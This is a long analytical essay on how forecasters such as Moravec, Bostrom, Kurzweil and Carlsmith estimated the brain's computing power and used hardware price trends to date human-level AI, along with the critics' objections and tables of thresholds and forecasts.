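Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher with a background in philosophy, made the most thorough attempt to settle on a figure. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for the funder then called Open Philanthropy and compared several methods:

- Model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks.
- Scale up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did.
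- Use the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy for computing to set an upper limit.
- Use the rate at which parts of the brain communicate, a method he discussed only briefly.

He gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms, which suggested that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put less than a 10 percent chance on the brain requiring more than 10^21. He trusted estimates like Moravec's less, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody knows how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does.

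Carlsmith's range is lower than Bostrom's upper figure might suggest, mainly because Carlsmith used a lower rate of neuron firing. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for each pulse that crosses a synapse, so his range implies 10^13 to 10^15 pulses per second in the whole brain, or roughly one per synapse every one to ten seconds. Bostrom had assumed 100 pulses per synapse per second, which seems to have been too high, as he had suspected of his inputs.

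The best argument for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. Carlsmith discussed a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of a cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, which Carlsmith converted into about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. He didn't treat this as strong evidence, because a smaller network might be enough and the team was predicting the neuron's behaviour very precisely. He also pointed out that a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can, even though it takes a supercomputer to predict one.

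Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely with the choice of neuron model alone. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says the simplest common model of a firing neuron requires 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. For the brain's 86 billion neurons, excluding synapses, that is between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents the flow of ions through the cell membrane, can require more than 1,000 operations per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, also excluding synapses.

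Other recent estimates vary just as widely. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes 1,000 to 10,000 operations per neuron update and 1,000 to 2,000 updates per second, which gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, but cites a range of 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature and says there is no canonical answer. Moravec's 10^14 is now toward the low end, though still within Carlsmith's range, and Kurzweil's 10^16 is near the middle.

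### How the date depends on each input

Suppose $1,000 bought 500 MIPS in 1998. Moravec's threshold of 100 million MIPS is 200,000 times higher, or 17.6 doublings away. The table shows when $1,000 would buy each of the main thresholds. It treats an instruction, a calculation and a floating-point operation as equal.

| Threshold (operations per second) | Doublings from 1998 | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 36 months |
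|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 20.9 | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 | 2061 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil, function) | 24.3 | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 | 2071 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom, upper end) | 27.6 | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 | 2081 |
| 10^19 (Kurzweil, detailed neurons) | 34.2 | 2032 | 2049 | 2066 | 2101 |

A threshold a hundred times higher adds 6.6 doublings, or a delay of seven years at the fastest rate in the table and 20 years at the slowest. The forecasters could therefore tolerate fairly large errors in their estimates of the brain's computing power. Bostrom noted that if he had underestimated that power by a factor of ten, his upper date would move by only three to five years. The threshold matters even less on Kurzweil's accelerating curve, where the thousandfold step from 10^16 to 10^19 takes less than nine years, compared with 16 years at a fixed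 doubling time of 19 months.

The doubling time has a larger effect, because any error in it applies to every doubling. With Moravec's threshold held fixed, the dates in the table range from 2016 to 2051. The yearly doubling that Moravec saw in the late 1990s would have given him 2016, but he predicted the 2020s, which fits a slower doubling time of 15 to 22 months.

The starting level is uncertain too. Moravec gave 500 MIPS as the power available to individual AI programs in 1998, but didn't say what the machines cost. The notebook computer Kurzweil used as an example offered 500 MIPS per $1,000 in 2003. Starting from that machine would make every date in the table five years later.

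A larger budget makes the date earlier. Bostrom and Moravec both used a threshold of 10^14, but Bostrom started from a 1997 supercomputer that was 3,000 times as fast as a 500-MIPS machine. That put him 11.6 doublings ahead, or 17 years at 18 months each, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between his date of 2008 and the table's 2024.

Moravec used a simple model to explore how budgets affect the date of full AI. He assumed that 1,000 researchers each had a 100-MIPS workstation, that full AI needed 100 million MIPS, and that the cost of computing halved every year. The workstations would be fast enough in year 20. If the funders dismissed seven-eighths of the researchers and spent the savings on hardware, each of the remaining 125 would have eight times the computing power, and their machines would be fast enough in year 17. With only ten researchers, each using a supercomputer that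 cost $10 million a year, the date would move up to year 14.

He doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials AI would take and how the rate of successful trials depended on both researchers and machines. The formula is incomplete in the same way, because it estimates when the hardware will be affordable but omits the work of learning how to use it.

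### How Moravec's own forecasts moved

Moravec had been making forecasts of this kind since the 1970s, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reviews how they had changed. The last column of the table shows the price-performance each forecast required, taking "a few billion dollars" as $3 billion and the price of a supercomputer as $10 million.

| Forecast made | Threshold (operations per second) | Budget | Expected date | Price-performance required |
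|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A few billion dollars | About 1984 | 0.3 MIPS per $1,000 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | One supercomputer | About 2000 | 100 MIPS per $1,000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | 1 million MIPS per $1,000 |
| Mid-1990s | 10^14 | $1,000 | About 2030 | 100 million MIPS per $1,000 |

The first threshold came from comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. In the mid-1980s Moravec replaced it with the retina calculation, scaled up by the number of neurons. A decade later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the threshold tenfold again.

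The budget Moravec assumed shrank over time for reasons unrelated to the brain. In 1974 he imagined a national effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, connecting a million microprocessors. By the end of the decade he had given up on that, but he hoped for a machine like those at the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s even one supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so he calculated when an ordinary research group, and later a household, could afford the hardware.

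His expected date slipped by about 46 years between the first forecast and the last. Over the same forecasts, the price-performance he required rose about 300 million times, or 28 doublings, which would take about 47 years at 20 months per doubling, close to the long-run average. The smaller budget accounts for more than three-quarters of those doublings and the higher threshold for the rest. So although the delay resembles the familiar pattern of AI always being a few decades away, it is not evidence that hardware was improving more slowly than he had expected.

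His writing from the time makes the early forecasts look less impressive. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) estimated that a human brain had about a million times the power of a PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the day, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. One of his calculations assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off every millisecond, which is the kind of count he later criticized in Sandberg's commentary. In the other, he estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second to a million-point image, while a PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation.

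In the 1978 version of the essay, he expected a million dollars to buy this much computing within about ten years, though he later remembered the budget as a few billion dollars. The 1978 forecast required nearly 1,000 MIPS per $1,000 by 1988, but by his later account, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990.

Part of the error was in the doubling time. Moravec's data showed the price of an electronic switch falling tenfold every five years, but he expected microprocessors to create a mass market and cut the price a hundredfold in the next five. This explains only a factor of ten, and most of the error was in the starting level. He priced a computer at $1,000 based on the cost of a processor and memory bought in quantity, and thought it would be only somewhat slower than a PDP-10. The VAX that went on sale in 1978 offered about 0.004 MIPS per $1,000 as a complete machine.

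Some AI researchers didn't think they had to wait for better hardware. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, argued that existing computers were already sufficient for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. If he was right, the trend in hardware could not be used to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

### Running a mind and training one

All of these thresholds are the computing speeds needed to run a finished mind in real time. They don't include the computing needed to produce one. A person takes about twenty years to grow up, and a machine that only just met a threshold and learned at a child's pace would take as long.

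In a short passage of his 1998 paper, Moravec argued that robots, unlike animals, would not each have to learn for themselves, because what one robot learns can be copied to all the others. He expected robots to follow the example of the speech recognition programs of the time, which developers trained for months or years before every customer received a fully trained copy. Large computers at the factory, "maybe supercomputers with 1,000 times the power" of a robot's own, would process the training data and condense the results into programs that ran on much less powerful processors.

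If the training had to fit the same $1,000 budget as the robot's computer, this factor of 1,000 would delay the date by 15 years at 18 months per doubling. But the manufacturer pays for the training once and can spread the cost over every robot it sells. The factory machine would cost $1 million at the price-performance of the robot's computer, or perhaps $10 million, since supercomputers cost more than personal computers for the same computing power. A large company could afford either, so the training needn't have delayed Moravec's date if his factor was about right.

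But he gave no calculation for it, and the amount of training could be far larger. Carlsmith cited an image recognition program that used about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and about 10^19, a billion times as many, in training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself while it learned.

These numbers can't be compared directly with Moravec's, because his is a ratio of speeds and the billion is a ratio of total operations. If the robot's computer takes one second to classify a picture, a factory machine 1,000 times as fast would finish the training in under 12 days. If the robot were instead learning a job in which each attempt takes a day, and also needed the equivalent of a billion attempts, the same factory machine would take about 2,700 years. A forecast of trained machines therefore depends on how many attempts a skill takes to learn and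 how long each attempt lasts, which an estimate of the brain's speed doesn't include.

Copying a brain instead of training a machine from scratch would still leave the problem of setting the model's values. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a human brain simulation built from simple model neurons and run on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors. The researchers first tuned a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then adjusted the full model repeatedly until its activity resembled real brain scans. The fitted simulation ran at least 65 times slower than a brain.

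Carlsmith noted that including the computing power needed for training would improve in one respect on the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil, who both had to argue separately that someone would write the software. Training turns computing power and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so an estimate of the training required is also a partial estimate of how hard the software is to create. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was using his figures to work out when it would become feasible to train different kinds of AI system. In this approach, the brain estimate helps to determine how large a system to train, and the date depends on how much training a system of that size needs.

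## The argument from cheap hardware to AGI, premise by premise

A price trend and an estimate of the brain's computing power give a date for brain-sized hardware, but not yet for AGI. That takes two more assumptions, one about what holds AI research back and one about how much people will pay for it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys will keep doubling every one to two years.
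2. We know roughly how much computing power the human brain has.
3. AI is short of computing power more than of anything else, so the software will follow once the hardware is there.
4. What matters is when a brain's worth of computing becomes cheap, at about $1,000.

If all four premises are true, AGI should arrive around when $1,000 buys as much computing power as a brain has. If AI lacks something other than computing power, the argument predicts only when the hardware will be available. If somebody is willing to spend far more than $1,000, AGI could come many years earlier.

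Moravec accepted all four premises. Bostrom based his calculation on the largest supercomputers instead of cheap machines, and he thought the software would need advances in neuroscience as well as hardware. Kurzweil called hardware as powerful as the brain "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected to learn the rest by studying the brain. If computing power doubles every 18 months, even a hundredfold error in estimating the brain's computing power changes the date when hardware matches it by only ten years. Critics focused mostly on the other premises.

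### Will computing keep getting cheaper?

Nobody in the debate thought that computing could get cheaper forever. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. Bostrom pointed out that even a civilization expanding at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, which regular doubling eventually outgrows. But that limit is a long way off, and Kurzweil didn't expect it to matter for a couple of centuries. A forecast for the 2020s depended on whether chip makers would run into problems much sooner.

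Engineers had predicted such trouble before. In the mid-1970s, according to Moravec, experienced engineers wrote articles warning that progress in shrinking chips would soon end. A chip then held about ten thousand components, and its finest details were approaching 3 micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light that printed them. The engineers warned that each component would soon contain so few impurity atoms that chance variation would ruin most of them. They also expected neighbouring wires to interfere with each other and chips to overheat, and they noted that radiation was already erasing data in the smaller memory cells. The industry got past all of these problems, and progress sped up. Moravec's explanation was that research laboratories had been developing solutions for years, but the engineers who wrote the warnings were busy perfecting the existing process and had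 barely noticed, and companies invested heavily in the alternatives only when they needed them.

He saw the same thing happening in 1996, when scientific magazines and national newspapers worried that progress might end within a decade. Chip features were approaching 0.1 micrometres, transistors would soon be so small that electrons would leak out by quantum tunnelling, and a new factory cost nearly a billion dollars.

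Better physics doesn't necessarily solve the problem of expensive factories. Moravec replied that less expensive factories could make the same chips in smaller quantities, and that companies built giant ones only because competition forced them to cut costs. He admitted that each chip from a smaller factory would cost more. His reply therefore supports the prediction that chips would get faster, but the forecasts also needed computing to get cheaper. A better reply is that the industry simply paid for more expensive factories. Bostrom, writing in 1997 and 1998, said that a modern factory could cost over $2 billion. He added that spending on chip research had grown to between $20 billion and $30 billion a year, and that progress could slow if this funding levelled off, as he expected it would sooner or later.

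The failed warnings show that a list of unsolved engineering problems is a poor guide to when progress will stop. But they are only two episodes, and the outcome of the second was still unknown when Moravec wrote. His own forecast also relied on inventions that nobody had made practical. He expected existing methods to last another decade, by which time a single chip might reach 100,000 MIPS. That is a thousandth of his threshold for the brain, so reaching the threshold would take about ten more doublings from new methods. His main candidates were quantum dots and single-electron transistors, which exploit the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they get smaller. At the time, researchers had demonstrated such circuits mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero.

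Kurzweil generalized from the industry's record. He called the integrated circuit the "fifth paradigm" of computing, after the electromechanical machines of the 1890 census, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology improves slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits, and in his view a new one takes over before the overall trend slows. He expected the sixth paradigm to be circuits built in three dimensions, and wrote that one cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. Critics often compared exponential trends to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until the food runs out. Kurzweil answered that technology draws mainly on earlier inventions, and that the stock of these keeps growing.

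This is a good reply to anyone who thought computing would stop improving when Moore's law ended. But four past changeovers are a small sample, and not all of them kept up the pace. Nordhaus's representative machines show no gain between 1900 and 1940, a period that includes two of Kurzweil's paradigms.

In *Postscript Re* (Lanier, 2000), the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier questioned whether exponential trends work as predictive models or whether people were connecting dots they had picked themselves. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil's larger story of acceleration from the first cells to the World Wide Web, because Kurzweil chose the milestones. It has less force against the price of computing, which people can measure. Lanier had also noted that dinosaurs didn't keep getting bigger. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that a larger body may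 or may not help an animal, while better price-performance is always an advantage. His reply explains why buyers will always want cheaper computing, but it doesn't show that engineers will always be able to supply it.

Bostrom took the most cautious position. He listed the options for the next few years, including extreme ultraviolet light, electron beams, stacked layers and new materials, and thought that Moore's law would probably hold for another ten or fifteen years. He didn't think the trend could support a forecast beyond about 2012. After that he would have to rely on what was physically possible, which at best shows what people could build if they wanted to, not when they would build it. By this standard, his range of 2004 to 2008 for a brain that needs 10^14 operations per second is more reliable than his range of 2015 to 2024 for one that needs 10^17, because only the first falls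 within the period he trusted.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

The main evidence that AI was short of computing power comes from the period between 1960 and 1990. According to Moravec, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful over those years, while the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS.

In *The big freeze* (1998), Moravec attributed the stall largely to funding. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Early results disappointed the funders, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 the US government kept up moderate support in case AI suddenly succeeded. That support paid for medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars, which by then were about as fast as the 704. Military funding fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories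 spent most of the 1970s on ageing PDP-10s at just under 1 MIPS. In the 1980s they bought VAX computers and then Sun-3 workstations, also at 1 MIPS. There were also more machines to pay for. The typical program did not speed up until after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

Programs seemed to become more capable as computing power grew. In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line on a mottled background, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch, as smart bombs did, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Moravec expected that finding three-dimensional objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS. He based this on existing programs that took about an hour to do it at 10 MIPS and would take less than four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. In this case, researchers had written the software before hardware was fast enough to make it useful.

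For other problems, a slow machine makes the experiment itself impractical. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and found a proof that mathematicians had failed to find in sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years.

Part of Moravec's case is that faster machines change how people write programs. At the end of the 1980s, on computers of about 10 MIPS, good programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typestyles from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. Speech recognition developed similarly. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognized a vocabulary of several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry,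 and an automatic process had tuned its word detectors on hundreds of hours of recorded speech. If fast enough computers can learn the details from examples, then faster hardware does lead to better software, because programmers have less to write.

Chess serves as a rough control group because its programs never got stuck at 1 MIPS. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and the programs' ratings climbed from about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions and, especially, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. The comparison is suggestive, but chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, which made it easier than most of AI for reasons unrelated to funding.

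If Moravec was right, AI's early failures are weak evidence about its prospects. Bostrom argued that AI "couldn't possibly have succeeded" in the 1970s and 1980s, because its computers had the power of an insect's brain, and that this cause of failure was disappearing. In an interview published with *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil instead compared the collapse of AI investment in the 1980s to the railway bust of the nineteenth century, and said that booms and busts often come before true revolutions. Bostrom's argument is much better, because many busts have not been followed by a revolution.

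### Fields that were short of knowledge

Hanson objected that Moravec had picked fields that suited his argument. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought progress there depended on processor speed. They had chosen problems in which progress seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained, and they blamed their slow progress on the enormous amount of knowledge that somebody would have to enter. If they were right about their own fields, faster computers wouldn't help much there.

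Moravec answered that the founders of the field had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying conscious thought. He believed that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether acquiring that much knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec didn't answer directly, but conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as "100 Teraops dumped on a few researchers overnight". Under existing conditions, he thought computing power determined the rate of progress.

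This concession is more important than Moravec suggested. A hundred teraops is 10^14 operations per second, his threshold for a human brain. He was admitting that hardware as powerful as a brain would not produce AI if it arrived suddenly, and that researchers would need years of experience with gradually improving machines. His examples of learning programs also suggest that hardware alone was not enough. Sphinx II needed fast processors, but it also needed voice recordings from thousands of volunteers, which better hardware could not supply.

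Włodzisław Duch, who simulated neural networks at a university in Poland, was surprised by how much Moravec emphasized speed. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme of the 1980s to build computers for AI. Its organizers had stressed how many logical inferences per second the machines would perform, and Duch thought not much came of the project. He didn't expect speed to solve problems such as how to represent complex knowledge, how to give machines common sense, and how much an intelligent machine needs a body. Speed was enough for chess, where programmers already knew how to search through moves, but he thought the board game go was much harder and everyday thinking harder still.

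Moravec replied that most AI researchers still underestimated scale. A human brain is only about a thousand times as large as a mouse's, yet nobody expects a mouse to match human intelligence. Computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. On this view, the Fifth Generation machines failed because they were far too small, so their failure is not evidence about larger machines.

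He may have been right, but the same reply could be used to excuse any failure until machines match the brain's computing power, so the premise is hard to test before then. He did offer an earlier check, predicting that robots would have the perception and movement skills of a lizard by 2010.

### Lanier on bad software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accepted that computing would keep getting cheaper. He wrote that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, which is what doubling every 18 months implies. But he thought software was hardly improving, and called this the "Great Shame of computer science".

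He even saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs get slower and more bloated as hardware improves. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier, indexing had taken about an hour. On his new laptop, which was much faster in every way, it had to run overnight.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose a program's work grows with the square of the amount of data. If a new computer is twice as fast and holds twice as much data, the program has four times as much work and takes twice as long. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. The capacity of Lanier's disk had grown faster than the speed of its connection to the rest of the machine. Finally, a small error can stop an entire large program, and the bigger a program gets, the more effort goes into making old pieces work with new ones.

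Growth in data is less of a problem for AGI than for a laptop, because the brain stays the same size. If somebody has a program that does what a brain does, faster hardware will eventually run it fast enough. The brittleness of software is a more serious objection, because somebody has to write that program first, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could.

Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that software would evolve by itself on fast enough machines. He answered that more than a decade of work on evolving programs had produced some impressive isolated results but nothing that made software in general better. He also suspected a trade-off between how quickly a system changes and how much it can change. Germs adapt to a new drug very quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He wrote that, if the forecasters had any credibility at all, the most important question about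 the future of mankind was whether bad software comes from human error or from the nature of software. He also admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved. Speech recognition is one of Moravec's examples of programs that had begun to learn.

In his reply, Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", meaning that people who struggle with today's difficulties fail to see where their field is heading. He recalled the biochemists of 1985 who were told that the human genome would be sequenced in 15 years. They had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it, so the goal seemed centuries away. But if the amount sequenced doubles each year, the whole genome is finished in the fourteenth year.

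The arithmetic is right, and it is a good warning against judging a doubling process by its early results, but it doesn't answer Lanier. Sequencing has a countable unit, and its rate was rising. Lanier complained that nothing comparable was doubling in software.

### Where the software would come from

None of the forecasters expected programmers to write a mind line by line. Bostrom doubted that Cyc, an encyclopedia-like system into which staff had been entering facts by hand for over a decade, would convince any sceptic that superintelligence was near. He proposed building a network that learns as a child does, by interacting with people and objects. It would need sufficient hardware, sensory input, the right learning rules and a suitable initial structure. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could supply the input. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules,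 and that neuroscientists were not far from finding them. He was sceptical about backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial networks, because it seemed to work well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but it later became the method for training the largest AI models.

That left the initial structure. If each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, the task might be hopeless. Bostrom gave several reasons to think otherwise:

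- Young brains can often compensate for damage to the cortex, because other areas take over the lost functions.
- When researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features.
- People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.
- The layout of the cortex is remarkably similar from one region to another, and even from one species to another.

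This suggests that much of the cortex is general-purpose tissue that specializes according to the input it receives. Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012. That was later than his earliest dates for the hardware, so he expected the hardware to be ready before the software if the brain needs only 10^14 operations per second.

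Kurzweil also wanted to copy the brain's design, and he expected better scanners to reveal it. Researchers could already slice and scan a frozen brain, though not yet quickly or finely enough. He expected that by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record every connection from close up. He cited Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which located and identified sounds in real time, as evidence that such data could become working programs. He wrote that efficient models of this kind need about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons they imitate could theoretically perform.

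Kurzweil's route treats the software problem as another hardware trend, since brain scanners improve along with computers. But researchers still have to work out what each scanned circuit does, as Watts did for hearing, and hardware prices can't be used to predict how fast they will do it.

Moravec relied on trial and error. Evolution had produced human intelligence through small steps, each useful in itself, and he estimated that this took at most about 10^18 survival experiments. He thought that engineers had already repeated much of this path about ten million times faster than evolution, and could sometimes look up how biology had solved a problem. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for the remaining steps, because a robot can't leave the hard parts of a problem to a human user as an office computer can. This makes steady progress plausible, but a million machines that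 each ran a thousand trials a second would still take about 32 years to run 10^18 trials. Engineers would therefore need to be far more efficient than evolution.

### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized these routes in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an MIT Technology Review article disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they held that human-level AI requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. They thought running existing software faster would not be enough.

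They expected the science to be slow because of what they called the complexity brake. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step is harder. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast the brain, in which evolution has shaped every structure to do a particular thing, with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. They didn't think that copying the brain would avoid the problem either. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* describes their comparison with a bird, whose complete anatomy doesn't tell an engineer how all the parts work together in flight.

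In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and had apparently not read his 2005 book. He said he wrote the book to answer such criticisms, including the claims that software is "stuck in the mud" and that the brain is too complicated. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether Allen or Kurzweil was right.

The 2001 essay already contained a good answer to the point about unique structures. Kurzweil noted that the human genome holds only about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, and estimated that the brain's initial design fits into about 100 million bytes. Moravec had made a similar comparison. An insect has a few hundred million bits of genome for a hundred thousand neurons, or several thousand bits per neuron, which is enough to specify each one. A human has a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, or a few hundredths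 of a bit per neuron. The human genome therefore can't describe every circuit in the brain individually and must use repeated patterns, which experience then shapes.

The genome's small size weakens the claim that the brain is hopelessly intricate, but it doesn't show when scientists will understand it. A short design can still be very hard to find, and the genome produces a brain only inside a growing body. Scientists can't learn what the finished circuits compute just by reading the genome. Allen and Greaves could accept that the genome is small and still doubt that scientists would understand the brain by 2045.

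Their assumption that the understanding has to come first was weaker. The programs that learned to read unusual typestyles did so without a theory of reading. If learning from examples could go much further, as Moravec expected, slow progress in brain science would matter much less.

### Why wait for a $1,000 brain?

Moravec thought that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the human brain's power, and that their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough. Yet he forecast humanlike machines for the 2020s, because he assumed that nobody would use a $20 million computer to do one person's work while millions of people were available for less. Requiring the hardware to cost about $1,000 therefore put about twenty years between the first sufficiently powerful machine and the latest date he forecast.

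Hanson objected that if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, funders should buy supercomputers for a few researchers and dismiss the rest. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money, since all its spending on computers over decades wouldn't have bought one serious supercomputer, let alone kept it running. Almost all such machines went to nuclear weapons laboratories or the National Security Agency's codebreakers, and even the national weather service had to make do with cheaper ones. The Cray and CDC machines that played chess did so only while being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. Some robotics groups tried to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision, but each took about five years to get working, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

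Moravec also estimated that pooling equipment, by taking it from 99 percent of AI sites and giving it to the other 1 percent, would have raised those sites' computing power a hundredfold, a gain of about seven years. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that the favored researchers would still have gained, because a tenth of the money for a hundredth of the researchers is ten times as much for each of them. At one doubling a year, that is worth more than three years.

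This exchange led Moravec to his model of research budgets, which prices a researcher and a basic workstation at $100,000 a year each.

| Researchers | Yearly computer budget for each | Starting speed | Year in which the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 100 MIPS | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 200 MIPS | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 800 MIPS | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 10,000 MIPS | 14 |

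Moravec reallocated only the hardware money. Dismissing 990 researchers would also save $99 million a year in salaries, and spending that on computers would double the speed again and bring the date forward to about year 13. The gain is modest because each further year gained requires doubling the spending, and this is the best argument for patience. The prices that Bostrom recorded support it. In 1997 a supercomputer that could do 3 trillion operations per second cost $94 million, and by October 1998 the US Department of Energy had ordered one more than three times as fast for $85 million, for delivery in 2000.

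Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries, because he thought many advances depend on luck and so require many attempts. Hanson considered the opposite extreme, in which adding researchers never makes each of them less productive. The best plan would then be to stop all AI research now and hire millions of people once the hardware becomes cheap enough. Nobody proposed this plan, but the argument implies it if hardware is all that matters.

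David Villa, another commentator on the paper, questioned whether $20 million was too much. He argued that physicists spent far more on testing one theory of particles against another, and that building a machine with human intelligence would settle whether such a machine is possible, which serious thinkers such as Roger Penrose doubted. Villa added that if a $20 million machine came close to human intelligence, one costing $30 million or $40 million might exceed it and could then help to design better and cheaper machines.

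Moravec answered that the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, because anyone who bought the computer would also have to keep it supplied with work. More importantly, nobody in power thought it would pay off. He compared AI to atomic physics before the Second World War, an oddball interest with little support until the atomic bomb. In the 1960s, governments had paid for automatic translation and the management of nuclear war on a national scale, but the hardware was so inadequate that even this money couldn't make up for it. He preferred to work patiently "towards AI around 2020" instead of campaigning for a crash project that might bring it a few years sooner.

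Villa's argument was stronger. Moravec's comparison with the price of one worker applies to a finished product, but the first humanlike machine would be a research project, and its developer could recover the cost from the copies. "A few years" is also hard to reconcile with Moravec's own figures, which put sufficiently powerful supercomputers at about 2008. His remaining point, that funders weren't interested, was true in 1998, but their opinion could change much faster than the price of hardware. He allowed for this himself when he wrote that Microsoft or another company might decide to give its researchers far more computing power.

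Bostrom never relied on the $1,000 condition. He thought AI laboratories might need less than the decade he had allowed them if funders came to appreciate the potential. He expected funding to follow because each step towards superintelligence would bring large profits and military advantages.

### Who predicted what

Several of the forecasters gave one date for the hardware and a later one for AGI, so they are easy to misquote. The table lists the two dates separately.

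| Forecaster | Trend | Sufficient hardware | AGI or beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Steady improvement of computer hardware | No separate date | 2005–2030, for superhuman intelligence |
| Moravec, 1998 | MIPS per $1,000 | 2020s, in cheap machines | By 2040, for a robot with human intellectual abilities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputer speed, doubling every 12 to 18 months | 2004–2024, in the best supercomputers | No fixed date; in 2008, less than 50 percent for superintelligence by 2033 |
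| Kurzweil, 1999–2005 | Speed per $1,000, with a shrinking doubling time | 2020–2023, for $1,000 | 2029 |
| Joy, 2000 | Moore's law, extended by molecular electronics | About 2030 | No separate date |
| Legg, about 2001 | Growth of computing power and data | No separate date | 50 percent by 2028 |

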